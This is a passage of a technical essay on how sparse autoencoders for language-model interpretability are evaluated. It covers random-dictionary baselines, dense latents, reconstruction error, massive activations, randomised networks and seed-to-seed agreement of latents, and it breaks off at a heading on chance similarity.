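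The collapse hardly affects the overall counts. Without this baseline, the trained SAE is significantly better in 20 of 29 probe comparisons instead of 21 of 30, and in 19 of 29 editing comparisons instead of 20 of 30. But Korznikov and colleagues recommend covariance directions for the frozen decoder, so anyone who follows their protocol should count the live latents before reading the scores, because beating a collapsed baseline is not evidence that a new SAE design works.

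### How unevenly a random dictionary fires

The random dictionary of Yang and colleagues uses a single threshold, set to match the SAE's average number of active coordinates. The number active varies widely between tokens. The mean is 122.6 but the median is only 50, so the half of tokens with the most active coordinates must average at least 195. On the sample used to set the threshold, 11 per cent of the coordinates never fire.

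Part of this comes from differences in length between activations. The product of a random direction and an activation grows in proportion to the activation's length, but the threshold stays fixed. Because the threshold is far out in the tail of the distribution of these products, a small change in length greatly changes the number of active coordinates. If a token activates 50 of the 131,072 coordinates, an activation 20 per cent longer would activate about 330, and one 20 per cent shorter would activate about two.

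The direction of the average activation causes a second imbalance, between coordinates rather than tokens. Suppose all activations have the same length and share a common part that accounts for half of their squared length, while the rest of each activation varies evenly in all directions. Some random directions lean towards the common part and others lean away from it. The table shows how often a coordinate fires depending on how far its direction leans towards the common part, which the first column gives in standard deviations.

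| Lean towards the common part | Share of tokens on which the coordinate fires |
|---|---|
| +3 | 8% |
| +2 | 0.8% |
| +1 | 1 in 3,000 |
| 0 | 1 in 180,000 |
| −1 | 1 in 30 million |

On average, a coordinate fires on about one in a thousand tokens, as in the real control. But about 36 per cent of the coordinates fire less than once per million tokens and would count as dead under the rule of Korznikov and colleagues, while about 120 fire on more than a tenth of all tokens. The real control has a smaller share of silent coordinates, though that share also depends on sample size.

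The SAE in the experiment doesn't have this problem to the same degree, because each of its latents has its own learned threshold. The comparison therefore changes both the directions and how well the thresholds fit them. The silent 11 per cent can't have lowered the random dictionary's performance much, since effective width matters so little for random directions. The uneven counts might have lowered it more, because Yang and colleagues average the codes over an item's tokens, and a few tokens with hundreds of active coordinates can dominate the item's random code.

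This seems unlikely to explain gaps as large as 0.5 on formal mathematics, but it could account for part of the smaller ones. The frozen encoder of Korznikov and colleagues learns a separate threshold for each random direction and has only 1 per cent dead latents, but it still trailed the trained SAE on one-latent probes in every set-up compared earlier. So, at least on that test, the advantage of learned directions doesn't depend on giving the random ones a crude threshold.

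### Latents that fire on much of the data

Sun and colleagues call a latent dense if it fires on more than 10 per cent of tokens. Dense latents take up a lot of the sparsity budget. With a budget of 160 active latents per token, fifty latents that each fire on half of all tokens use an average of 25 places. Dense latents are also hard to interpret from the texts on which they fire, and some researchers suspected that they were a by-product of training.

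To test this, Sun and colleagues took an SAE trained on layer 25 of Gemma-2-2B, removed the subspace spanned by its dense latents from the activations, and trained a new SAE on what was left. The new SAE had almost no dense latents. When they instead removed the subspace spanned by an equal number of non-dense latents, dense latents appeared as before. The result held for dictionaries of 16,384 and 32,768 latents. Longer training didn't reduce the number of dense latents.

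The experiment shows that dense latents reflect something in the activations rather than a quirk of training. It is weaker evidence that they represent features. In the hypothetical example above, over a hundred random directions were dense only because they pointed partly along the average activation, and removing that average would have made them sparse too. The control removes the directions of the same number of latents but presumably much less variance, so it doesn't distinguish a meaningful signal from any direction along which activations are large.

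The directions of frequently firing latents partly explain why they fire so often. Most latents that fire on more than 30 per cent of tokens have a partner with nearly opposite encoder and decoder directions. A latent's activation can't be negative, so an SAE needs two latents to represent a quantity that can be positive or negative, one for each sign. If the quantity is rarely close to zero, one or the other fires on almost every token.

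Better evidence that the latents matter comes from what they track and how the model changes when researchers intervene on them. Some track the distance from the start of a sentence, paragraph or whole text, which is relevant at every token. Near the end of the network, others promote words with a given first letter. One of these fires on 16 per cent of tokens, and 98 of the 100 tokens it affects most begin with R. Removing another latent's direction changes how uncertain the model is about the next token. This effect is much smaller when researchers hold fixed the normalisation step that rescales activations, so the model seems to use this direction to adjust its confidence.

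Another group of latents is hard to interpret with any method that assumes fixed meanings. One pair of opposite latents seemed to separate facts about casinos from the search for a buyer in one text, and healthcare from a press conference in another. Sun and colleagues pushed the model's activations towards one side of such a pair and had a language model judge which side the continuation resembled. For the 11 pairs with the strongest effects, the judge found 2 to 5 per cent of cases unclear when given examples from the same text, and 53 to 80 per cent when given examples from other texts. These latents may track the current topic, whatever it is. If so, a one-latent probe for any particular topic would score badly even though the model uses the direction.

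So dense latents are more than artefacts, but their density doesn't show that they are meaningful. They can also distort a comparison in either direction. In the matching experiments, a few of them could dominate an unweighted cosine. They can also raise interpretability scores, because a latent that fires almost everywhere is trivial to describe. Gao and colleagues found that SAEs with 2,048 latents and 512 active at a time had latents that were easy to explain on average, because many fired extremely often.

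### Matching the whole distribution

A fair control for an SAE should have similar numbers of dead, rarely firing and dense latents, not just the same average firing rate. One simple approach is to compare only latents within a band of firing rates. In an appendix, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained and randomly initialised SAEs on CLIP this way, selecting latents that fired less than 0.1 per cent of the time and looking at images that activated them to different degrees. Some trained latents in layers 3 and 9 showed clearer concepts than the random ones, but many in layers 5 and 7 were ambiguous. The comparison includes no scores, and because the band has only an upper limit, the latents in it can still have very different firing rates.

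Individual thresholds can match the rates almost exactly. First measure the firing rate $p_j$ of every SAE latent on a large sample. Then draw the same number of random directions $r_j$, assign each one a rate from the list, and set its threshold to

$$\theta_j = Q_{1-p_j}\!\left(r_j^\top x\right),$$

the value that $r_j^\top x$ exceeds on a share $p_j$ of tokens. The control now has the SAE's full distribution of rates. Its L0 also matches, because L0 is the sum of the rates, and so does its share of dead latents.

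Calibration takes more text for rare latents. Estimating a firing rate to within about 10 per cent takes around 100 firings, so a latent that fires once per 100,000 tokens requires 10 million tokens. The match also needs checking on fresh text, preferably from the task itself, because equal rates on web pages don't guarantee equal rates on Lean proofs.

Matching firing rates doesn't ensure that the number of active coordinates per token also matches, because activations with large norms will still activate many random coordinates at once. Scaling every activation to the same norm before applying the directions prevents this, and Gao and colleagues already do so before training their SAEs. Researchers can then compare the spread of active counts as well as the mean, which would have revealed the median of 50 in the symbolic-matching control.

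This control uses information from training, because its firing rates come from the SAE. If those rates are part of what an SAE learns, matching them gives the random dictionary some of the benefit of training. A control with one global threshold avoids this, but can make random directions look worse than they are. The gap between the two controls' scores measures how much the thresholds contribute. The SAE's lead over the matched control is much better evidence for its directions than its lead over the global-threshold control.

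## Reconstruction error

Two dictionaries can have the same width, L0 and firing rates but differ in how much of the activation they reconstruct. At layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, the trained BatchTopK SAE of Korznikov and colleagues explains 0.852 of the variance, while its frozen versions explain between 0.112 and 0.785. If the trained SAE does better on a task, the cause could be better directions, a more complete reconstruction, or both.

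### What a missing 15 per cent can contain

Explained variance is an average over directions, weighted by how much the activations vary along each one. Let $s_i$ be the share of the total variance along the $i$-th principal direction, and let $\text{EV}_i$ be the explained variance along that direction alone. Then

$$1-\text{EV} = \sum_i s_i\,(1-\text{EV}_i).$$

Missing a direction with 10 per cent of the variance adds a hundred times as much reconstruction error as missing one with 0.1 per cent. Training therefore favours high-variance directions, whatever they represent.

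At an explained variance of 0.85, the reconstruction could be missing fifteen features that each account for 1 per cent of the variance. Leaving out a rare feature lowers explained variance even less. Suppose a yes/no feature is on for one token in a thousand, and its squared strength is a tenth of the activations' total variance. It contributes about $0.001 \times 0.1$, or 0.01 per cent, of the variance. The reconstruction could be missing 1,500 such features, although each one makes up a large part of the activation whenever it is on.

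A reconstruction could also leave the same 15 per cent of the variance unexplained without losing any features. Suppose it shrinks every activation towards the mean by 39 per cent and is otherwise perfect. The unexplained share is then $0.39^2 \approx 0.15$, yet every linear probe still works once its weights are rescaled. An explained variance of 0.85 therefore doesn't show whether the reconstruction has lost 1,500 features or none.

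### How the error can bias a comparison

Reconstruction error can make an SAE perform worse than a dense random projection. Suppose a feature accounts for 1 per cent of the variance and the SAE has no latent for it. A full probe on the projection can read the feature, but a full probe on the SAE's code can do no better than chance unless other latents correlate with the feature. This can happen even if the SAE's directions are perfect for every feature it learned, so the worse result shows that the SAE is missing a feature but is not evidence about the quality of its existing directions.

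In editing tests, the error tends to favour the trained SAE over a frozen baseline. Write the activation as $x = \hat{x} + e$, where $e$ is the reconstruction error, and suppose an edit changes latent $j$ by $\Delta z_j$. There are two ways to write the result back into the model:

$$h = \hat{x} + \sum_j \Delta z_j\,d_j \qquad\text{or}\qquad h = x + \sum_j \Delta z_j\,d_j .$$

The two versions differ by exactly $e$. The version on the left removes the error from the activation even when no latent changes. A baseline that explains 0.43 of the variance therefore removes more than half of the variance at the city's name before any edit is made. The model may then give wrong answers about attributes that the edit didn't target, which lowers Isolation.

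The RAVEL test in SAEBench appears to work this way. The trained mask is allowed to select no latents, yet Chanin's random SAE and the frozen encoders with covariance directions at layer 12 both scored well below 0.5, the score of an edit that changes nothing.

### What the error contains

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2025), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, measured how much of an SAE's reconstruction error a linear function of the activation can predict. They used public SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and about 247,000 activations from the Pile, a large text collection. They skipped the first 200 tokens of each passage because SAEs reconstruct early tokens more easily. They fitted the linear function on 150,000 of these activations and tested it on the rest.

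The linear function predicted between 15 and 72 per cent of the variance of the error vector, depending on the SAE, and typically about half. A linear probe usually explained 70 to 95 per cent of the variance of the error's squared length. A small SAE's error on a token also predicts a much larger SAE's error on the same token well.

If an SAE lacks certain features, and their directions barely overlap with the others, the error is roughly the projection of the activation onto those directions, which would make it linearly predictable. Shrinkage would also make the error linearly predictable, but Engels and colleagues found that it wasn't the main cause.

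When the researchers trained new SAEs on each part of the error, the SAE trained on the nonlinear part reconstructed its data less well than the one trained on the linear part, and its latents were harder to describe. They infer that the nonlinear part contains fewer features that a larger SAE could still learn. Even so, both parts raise the model's prediction loss in proportion to their size. Computing better codes for each input reduced the nonlinear error only slightly, so the limits of a one-step encoder explain little of it.

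In middle layers, at a fixed L0, a wider dictionary mainly reduces the linear part. For SAEs with an L0 of about 60 at layer 20 of Gemma-2-9B, the fitted curve for the unexplained share of the variance is

$$0.186 + 2.708\,W^{-0.317},$$

where $W$ is the number of latents. This gives 31 per cent for 16,384 latents and 22 per cent for about a million. The nonlinear part stays near 12 per cent throughout, so the linear part falls from about 19 per cent to about 10. The curve implies that some linear error would remain even in an infinitely wide SAE, but that is an extrapolation. The nonlinear part also shrinks when more latents may be active.

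A full probe on a dense random projection has access to any information in the linear error, which the SAE's code may lack. But the regression alone doesn't prove that the code lacks this information, because a latent that fires at the right times with the wrong strength leaves a predictable error along a feature the code still represents.

According to Engels and colleagues, Gurnee found in 2024 that replacing activations with SAE reconstructions raised the model's loss more than random perturbations of the same length as the reconstruction error did. He called the errors pathological. Two follow-ups from the same year found that the extra loss disappears when the random baseline instead perturbs the activation along the difference between two real activations.

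The same issue arises when choosing between uniform and covariance directions for a random dictionary. A uniformly random perturbation lies mostly along directions in which activations hardly vary, and the model may be insensitive to those. The difference between two activations lies along directions the model uses. Gurnee's result therefore shows that SAE errors do more harm than uniform noise, but the follow-ups weaken the claim that they do more harm than other errors that resemble real variation.

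### When one direction holds nearly all the variance

In many language models, a few tokens, often the first in a text, have enormous activation values in a few dimensions. Researchers call these values massive activations. Later tokens direct much of their attention to the tokens that have them, regardless of content. A few massive activations can dominate the variance of the whole dataset and any score based on squared error.

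Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, trained TopK SAEs on the middle layers of ten models, with 64 latents active at a time. In these layers, the first principal component (PC1), which is the direction of greatest variance, accounts for about 70 to 99.9 per cent of the variance. The SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so nearly all the error lies outside it. If $w_1$ is PC1's share of the variance, the unexplained share outside PC1 is

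$$1-\text{EV}_{\text{outside}} \approx \frac{1-\text{EV}}{1-w_1}.$$

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Explained variance | Explained variance outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 77.6% | 0.953 | 0.792 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.992 | 0.745 |
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.996 | 0.859 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.9996 | 0.670 |

The Qwen SAE explains the largest share of total variance of the four, but the smallest share of the variance outside the first principal component (PC1), where it leaves a third unexplained.

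PC1 also makes the directions of some latents arbitrary. One latent pointing along PC1, direction $v$, could reconstruct the component, but two latents with directions $\cos\theta\,v + \sin\theta\,u$ and $\cos\theta\,v - \sin\theta\,u$ could also do so, where $u$ is any direction perpendicular to $v$. When both fire equally, the parts along $u$ cancel. Training a TopK SAE does not penalize large latent values, so each run can produce a different $u$ and $\theta$. Delisle and Tan call these partly aligned latents "tiles".

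Deleting a single tile breaks the cancellation. Suppose $\theta$ is 80 degrees and the component along PC1 has length $a$. Deleting both latents leaves a squared error of $a^2$, but deleting only one leaves $a^2/(4\cos^2\theta)$, which is about $8.3\,a^2$. Tiles therefore look extremely important when latents are ranked by how much worse the model performs without them. They make up about 1 per cent of the live latents, but in the worst-affected models they fill most of the top 50. On average, 47 of GPT-2's 50 most important latents had no close match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 latents picked at random.

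A penalty on large latent values should make tiles less common, because a poorly aligned latent needs a larger value to reconstruct PC1. On GPT-2, adding this penalty raised the share of top-50 latents with a match in another run from 6 to 95 per cent, while L0 and the error outside PC1 changed by less than 1 per cent. This result is good evidence for the proposed mechanism.

Delisle and Tan recommend a remedy called PC1 bypass, which leaves the training loss function unchanged. They subtract the PC1 component from each centred activation, train the SAE on what is left, and add the component back to the reconstruction. Bypass lowered the error outside PC1 by 34 per cent on Qwen and by 1 to 5 per cent on the other models. On Qwen, replacing the activations with the SAE's reconstruction raised the model's loss by 0.065 nats per token with bypass and 0.115 without. In the models where the most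 important latents had been unusually hard to reproduce, bypass raised the share of these latents with a match from 4–40 per cent to 73–99.5 per cent.

Part of the gain comes from freeing latents that the standard SAE uses for PC1. On tokens with massive activations, the standard SAEs for GPT-2 and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on PC1 and directions partly aligned with it. Bypass also uses one extra number per token, but reducing the SAE to 63 active latents to offset this kept between two thirds and nearly all of the improvement in the four models tested.

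PC1 contains little information about the text, but the model depends on it. Replacing the PC1 component with its average raised the loss of Llama-3.1-8B from 2.60 to 4.61 nats. Replacing it with the average for the token's position left the loss at 2.60, so the model seems to depend on a nearly constant signal there. Reconstructing PC1 well is therefore useful, but it isn't evidence that the SAE has found concepts.

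Massive activations can harm a random dictionary with a single threshold even more than an SAE, because more of the dictionary's coordinates fire when an activation is longer. If each coordinate fires on one ordinary token in a thousand, about 38 per cent of the coordinates would fire on a token whose activation is ten times as long. If 1 per cent of tokens were that long, they would produce roughly four fifths of all firings, and the L0 would mostly reflect those tokens.

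The effect probably has little influence on the results of Korznikov and colleagues. Their trained SAEs explain 80.5 per cent of the variance at layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. If PC1 held 97 per cent of the variance, as it does in the closely related Llama-3.1-8B, reconstructing PC1 alone would explain at least that much. They must therefore have excluded or rescaled the massive activations, unless their SAEs reconstructed PC1 unusually badly. Excluding the first token reduces PC1's share to about 3 per cent in Llama-3.1-8B and 4 per cent in GPT-2, but leaves it at 99.7 per cent in Qwen.

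### Better reconstruction without better probes

Delisle and Tan also trained probes on four text-classification datasets covering sentiment, news topics and emotions. They averaged each latent's activation over up to 64 tokens and picked the latents that shared the most information with the labels. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent, where guessing would average about 35 if the classes were equally common.

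| Model | Dense activation | 100 latents | 20 latents | 20 latents, bypass | 20 latents picked at random | PC1 only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 80.0 | 79.0 | 75.1 | 74.8 | 47.8 | 38.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 86.0 | 83.9 | 80.5 | 80.8 | 48.3 | 39.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.4 | 83.3 | 79.4 | 79.3 | 45.5 | 38.4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 86.2 | 82.0 | 78.9 | 79.3 | 46.7 | 38.7 |

PC1 accounts for most of the variance, but predicting from PC1 alone is hardly better than guessing. Removing it from the dense activation changes the dense probe's accuracy by less than 0.2 points. On Qwen, bypass reduces the reconstruction error outside PC1 by a third, but the 20-latent probe improves by only 0.4 points (95 per cent interval −0.1 to 0.9).

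The SAEs leave 14 to 33 per cent of the variance outside PC1 unexplained, yet a probe on 100 latents scores within 1 to 4 points of the dense probe. Given enough labels, a probe on all the latents should do at least as well as one on 100, so the information the SAEs drop can lower scores by only a few points on these tasks. However, the tasks concern broad properties such as sentiment, and an SAE is more likely to drop rare features than broad ones.

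The latents picked at random, without looking at the labels, come from the trained SAE rather than from a random dictionary. The gap of about 30 points between them and the selected latents therefore measures the value of selection. Measuring the value of learned directions would require selecting the best 20 coordinates of a random dictionary in the same way.

The frozen baselines of Korznikov and colleagues allow a wider range of comparisons. The results below are for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B at an L0 of 160.

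| Variant | Explained variance, BatchTopK | Probe, 1 latent | Probe, 5 latents | Explained variance, JumpReLU | Probe, 1 latent | Probe, 5 latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.852 | 0.704 | 0.843 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.789 | 0.672 | 0.735 |
| Frozen decoder, covariance | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.578 | 0.694 | 0.790 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.457 | 0.702 | 0.771 |
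| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.609 | 0.635 | 0.747 |
| Frozen encoder, covariance | 0.112 | 0.609 | 0.682 | −0.017 | 0.652 | 0.720 |

The two JumpReLU frozen encoders differ by 0.63 in explained variance, but their one-latent scores are close, at 0.635 and 0.652. The SAE that explains none of the variance scores slightly higher, though a gap of 0.017 could easily be chance with three seeds, and the order reverses with five latents. Their editing scores differ more, at 0.623 and 0.423.

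The decoder baselines show the same pattern. The soft-frozen decoder explains far more variance than the fully frozen one, but its five-latent probe scores are lower in both designs. For BatchTopK, tightening the limit on how far the decoder columns can turn gives the following results.

| Minimum cosine with the random start | Explained variance | Probe, 1 latent |
|---|---|---|
| no limit (fully trained) | 0.852 | 0.721 |
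| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 |
| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 |
| 1 (fully frozen, uniform) | 0.430 | 0.669 |

Explained variance falls at every step. The probe score also falls at first, but it is higher with a fully frozen decoder than at any of the intermediate limits.

These pairs show that a dictionary can reconstruct badly and still probe as well as one that reconstructs much better. But the variants also differ in their encoder directions or in how training shaped them, so the pairs don't rule out an effect of reconstruction on probing. Chanin's scrambled SAE is a cleaner test because it kept the trained encoder and ruined only the reconstruction, and its probe scores hardly changed.

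A code with an explained variance near zero may still be useful on most tokens, because a few tokens can greatly lower the average. Delisle and Tan give an example from Qwen Scope, a public collection of SAEs trained without the largest activations. One of these SAEs has an explained variance of −0.02 on all tokens, but 0.76 when the 0.8 per cent of tokens with the largest activations are excluded. A few tokens might also have lowered the frozen encoder's explained variance to −0.017. Its standard deviation across seeds is 0.076, compared with 0.004 or less for the other variants in the table.

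Across all six variants, the correlation between explained variance and the one-latent probe score is 0.80 for BatchTopK and 0.38 for JumpReLU, while the correlation between explained variance and the editing score is about 0.94 for both. Six points are too few to put much weight on these figures, but the pattern is what one would expect if poor reconstructions damage the model during edits. Reconstruction can't be the only cause, because with BatchTopK, covariance directions raise the frozen decoder's explained variance from 0.430 to 0.570 but leave its editing score at about 0.56.

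Ranking SAEs by total squared error can even put them in the wrong order. Whitening the Qwen activations before training keeps high-variance directions from dominating. It more than doubled the SAE's total error but reduced the error outside PC1 by 39 per cent, and the model predicted text better with the whitened SAE's reconstruction than with the standard SAE's. Delisle and Tan also cite a 2025 study by Saraswatula and Klindt, who found that whitening improves sparse probing even though it makes the reconstruction less accurate.

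### Separating the error from the directions

Probing the latents, the reconstruction and the error separately can show which of them encode a property, but this requires full probes and enough labels. The table applies to properties that a probe can read from the dense activation.

| Latents | Reconstruction | Error | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| readable | readable | not readable | the SAE kept the property |
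| readable | readable | readable | the SAE kept it but got its strength wrong, or kept only part of it |
| readable | not readable | readable | the encoder detects it, but the decoder doesn't write it back |
| not readable | not readable | readable | the SAE dropped it |
| not readable | not readable | not readable | reading it requires the reconstruction and the error together |

Any information that a linear probe can read from the reconstruction can also be read linearly from the latents, because the reconstruction is a weighted sum of the latents plus a constant. A probe that succeeds on the error alone doesn't show that the reconstruction lost information, since a shrunken reconstruction also leaves a readable error. For a random dictionary, one can fit a linear decoder that reconstructs the activations from the code, then run the same three probes.

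The usual control for edits is to keep the error term, as in the right-hand formula given earlier. The activation then stays exactly the same when no latent changes, so a poor reconstruction can't lower Isolation by itself. But keeping the error term can also make edits less effective. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by copying five latents from a sentence whose subject had the other number. They counted a success only if copying from a sentence whose subject had the same number also left the choice unchanged. They ran one experiment with the error term kept and another on the reconstruction alone. The table gives success rates for latents chosen after excluding those aligned with PC1.

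| Model | Error kept | Bare reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 9% | 34% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 32% | 67% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 4% | 17% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 65% | 77% |

The edits worked more often without the error in all four models. The error may contain some information about the original subject, which would counteract the edit. The two experiments also used different rules for choosing the five latents, so the error may not explain the whole difference. But leaving out the error can evidently help an edit as well as hurt it. A careful comparison would test each edit with and without the error, and would also insert each reconstruction with no latent changed to measure the damage it does on its own.

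Researchers can also compare dictionaries at equal explained variance instead of equal L0, by allowing more active latents in the dictionary that reconstructs worse or fewer in the one that reconstructs better. If a trained SAE still gives better probing or editing results, more complete reconstruction is unlikely to be the reason.

A tie at equal explained variance is harder to interpret, because better reconstruction is one of the benefits of learning. Delisle and Tan report that a Gemma Scope SAE with about 65,000 latents explains 0.787 of the variance at layer 12 with 38 latents active. The soft-frozen decoder of Korznikov and colleagues needs 160 active latents to explain 0.785. The two studies used different text, so the match is approximate. Equalising explained variance here would mean comparing a code of about 38 active latents with one of 160, and a tie would not reflect that the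 learned dictionary needed only about a quarter as many. Matching the explained variance of the fully frozen baselines would remove even more of the trained SAE's advantage.

Two dictionaries with equal explained variance can also lose different information. One could drop fifteen features entirely while the other shrinks every feature a little. A comparison at equal L0 measures the whole benefit of learning, including better reconstruction, while a comparison at equal explained variance measures the benefit apart from better reconstruction. Researchers who report both should calculate explained variance without PC1 wherever massive activations are present. Otherwise, they will mostly be matching how well the dictionaries reconstruct a single direction.

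## Tests against random networks, new seeds and chance similarity

The comparisons so far replaced a trained dictionary with a random one and left the language model unchanged. Researchers have also replaced the trained model with a random one, and trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random seeds. People cite all these experiments as evidence on whether SAE latents are real features, but "real" can mean at least four things, and a latent can be real in one sense and not another.

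### Four meanings of "real"

A feature can be real in the sense that it helped generate the activations, as features in synthetic data do by construction. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs on long-tailed synthetic data, and most of the SAEs had no latents for the rare features. Those features would therefore not show up consistently across training runs, even though they helped generate the data.

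A latent can also count as real because it recurs across independent training runs. Recurrence doesn't guarantee that the model uses the latent. In a small forecasting network discussed below, latents for the level of a share price recurred across runs, but changing them affected the forecast no more than changing random latents did.

People who want to edit or monitor a model usually mean that the model computes with the unit. Some of the dense latents that Sun and colleagues studied meet this standard, because pushing activations along them changed how the model continued a text. But no fixed description fits them, because the same latent separated different topics in different texts.

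Finally, a latent can be real in the sense that a person can describe what it responds to. A fifth of the random directions that Shen's classifier selected for trial completion had names that passed the standard test, but a new random draw would have produced different directions. Describable latents can also mislead people about what the model computes. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* gives evidence that latents that seem to track reasoning can instead track simpler patterns that accompany it. Steering with these latents changed benchmark results very little.

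### Randomising the model

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on networks with random weights. They used variants of Pythia, a family of open language models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights. The variants differ in their embeddings, the vectors that first represent each token, and in their remaining weights.

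| Variant | Embeddings | Other weights |
|---|---|---|
| Trained | trained | trained |
| Re-randomised, embeddings kept | trained | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Re-randomised throughout | random, with the trained mean and variance | random, with the mean and variance of each trained matrix |
| Step 0 | the model's own starting values | the model's own starting values |
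| Control | a new random vector every time a token occurs | trained |

In every variant except the control, a given token always has the same embedding. The SAEs were TopK models trained on 100 million tokens, with 64 latents per dimension and 32 active at a time.

A language model first wrote a description of each latent. In a test called fuzzing, the model was then given passages with some tokens marked and judged whether those tokens were the ones that activate the latent. Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents per SAE this way, using the area under the ROC curve, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement.

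On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the control stayed near 0.5. The trained and random networks were also closer to each other than to the control in explained variance and in the cosine similarity between activations and reconstructions. Training SAEs on ten times as much text, or changing their width, gave similar results. In the smallest models, however, the random networks scored lower than the trained ones on fuzzing.

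Another common measure compares how well the model predicts text from reconstructed activations and from the originals. It is uninformative for a random network, which predicts text very badly with either.

The measure that did separate the networks was the variety of tokens on which a latent fires. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest examples. The token entropy is

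$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t .$$

A latent that fires on a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that fires equally on eight tokens has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained networks, entropy rose from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract properties. In random networks it was generally lower and didn't rise in this way.

A random sample of latents from Pythia-6.9B illustrates the difference. At layer 12 of the step-0 network, the texts that most strongly activated one latent all contained the word "trainers", but they were about tennis coaches, medical simulators and running shoes. At layer 8 of the trained network, the texts that most strongly activated one latent were all about economic development.

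The control had high entropy at every layer, but its latents were nearly impossible to describe, so high entropy alone isn't a sign of quality. The trained network stood out because some of its latents fired on many different tokens and still had accurate descriptions. In the random networks, descriptions tended to become less accurate as the variety of tokens grew.

### What survives in a random network

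Heap and colleagues randomised the model but trained every SAE normally, both encoder and decoder. Their experiment therefore tests whether a high score requires a trained model. It can't show that random directions read activations as well as learned ones, because SAE training could have found excellent directions in a random network's activations, if any existed. The experiments with frozen encoders and random dictionaries test that claim.

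There may well have been. Most words are rare, so text is sparse before any network processes it. Suppose the input is a sum of sparse features, $x = Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are their directions and $z$ holds their strengths. Multiplying by a random weight matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)z .$$

The directions change, but the strengths stay the same, so they are just as sparse. Real networks also apply nonlinear functions, but each layer of Pythia adds its output to the existing vector, so the token's embedding stays in the sum.

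The sizes of the SAEs fit this explanation. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens. The SAEs for the 6.9-billion-parameter model have 262,144 latents, enough for several per token, while those for the 70-million-parameter model have only 32,768. Random networks might have scored lower at the smallest size because their SAEs had too few latents to represent individual tokens.

Random networks may also create sparsity themselves. Heap and colleagues passed two kinds of artificial data, sparse sums and Gaussian noise, through a small untrained network. The sparse sums were much easier for SAEs to encode than the noise before passing through the network, but only slightly easier afterward. They leave open how much of the result in language models comes from the text and how much from the network.

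Either explanation is a better defense of the SAEs than of the scores. The "trainers" latent corresponds to something that helped generate the activations, and a person can describe it. But if fuzzing scores are equally high for a network that has learned nothing, they can't be evidence that a latent reflects what a network has learned. Some latents in a trained model presumably also detect only single words, and you can't tell from an average fuzzing score how many.

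Other tests have distinguished trained networks from random ones. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic study in which interpretability scores distinguished the two for a one-layer language model, and a 2024 study of chess models in which SAEs extracted far more of the game's structure from the trained network. They point out that a useful chess concept, such as a fork, need not be rare in the way most words are. The chess result suggests that tests work better when they use concepts that aren't directly visible in the input. Heap and colleagues don't claim that SAEs find nothing more in trained networks than in random ones.

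### Agreement between two seeds

Two SAEs can learn the same latents in a different order, so comparing them requires matching their latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, used the Hungarian algorithm, which pairs each latent in one SAE with exactly one in the other to maximize total cosine similarity. They computed one matching from the encoder directions and another from the decoder directions. A latent counts as shared if it has the same partner in both matchings and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

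Two SAEs with 32,768 latents each, trained on the same Pythia-160M activations in the same order, shared 42 per cent of their latents. For SAEs with 131,072 latents trained on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. These figures are low if SAEs are expected to give a complete list of the model's features, but very high compared with chance. In the 768 dimensions of Pythia-160M, the best match to a given latent among 32,768 random directions has a cosine of only about 0.16, so two random dictionaries would share almost no directions at a threshold of 0.7.

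Runs may overlap only partly because the model has far more features than the SAE has latents, and each run learns a different selection. If every feature were equally likely to be learned, and two runs shared 42 per cent of their latents, the probability that a latent from one run was missing from eight other runs would be $0.58^8$, or about 1.3 per cent. But when Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs, about 35 per cent of latents appeared in only one. So some latents must be much more likely to recur than others, and a large group hardly ever does.

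Many of these unshared latents, which Paulo and Belrose call orphans, look meaningful. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87, compared with about 0.5 for guessing. Its partner in the other SAE had a similarity of 0.10 and fired on short groups of characters inside longer words. Shared latents had better descriptions on average, but anyone who trained only the other SAE would probably not have found the legal citation latent.

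The overlap fell with wider dictionaries and more active latents, and rose with longer training. It was higher among ReLU SAEs than among TopK SAEs, even at similar sparsity, although TopK was best at finding the true features in the synthetic tests. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same random seed, so similarity between two of them may partly reflect that shared seed.

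### Chance similarity

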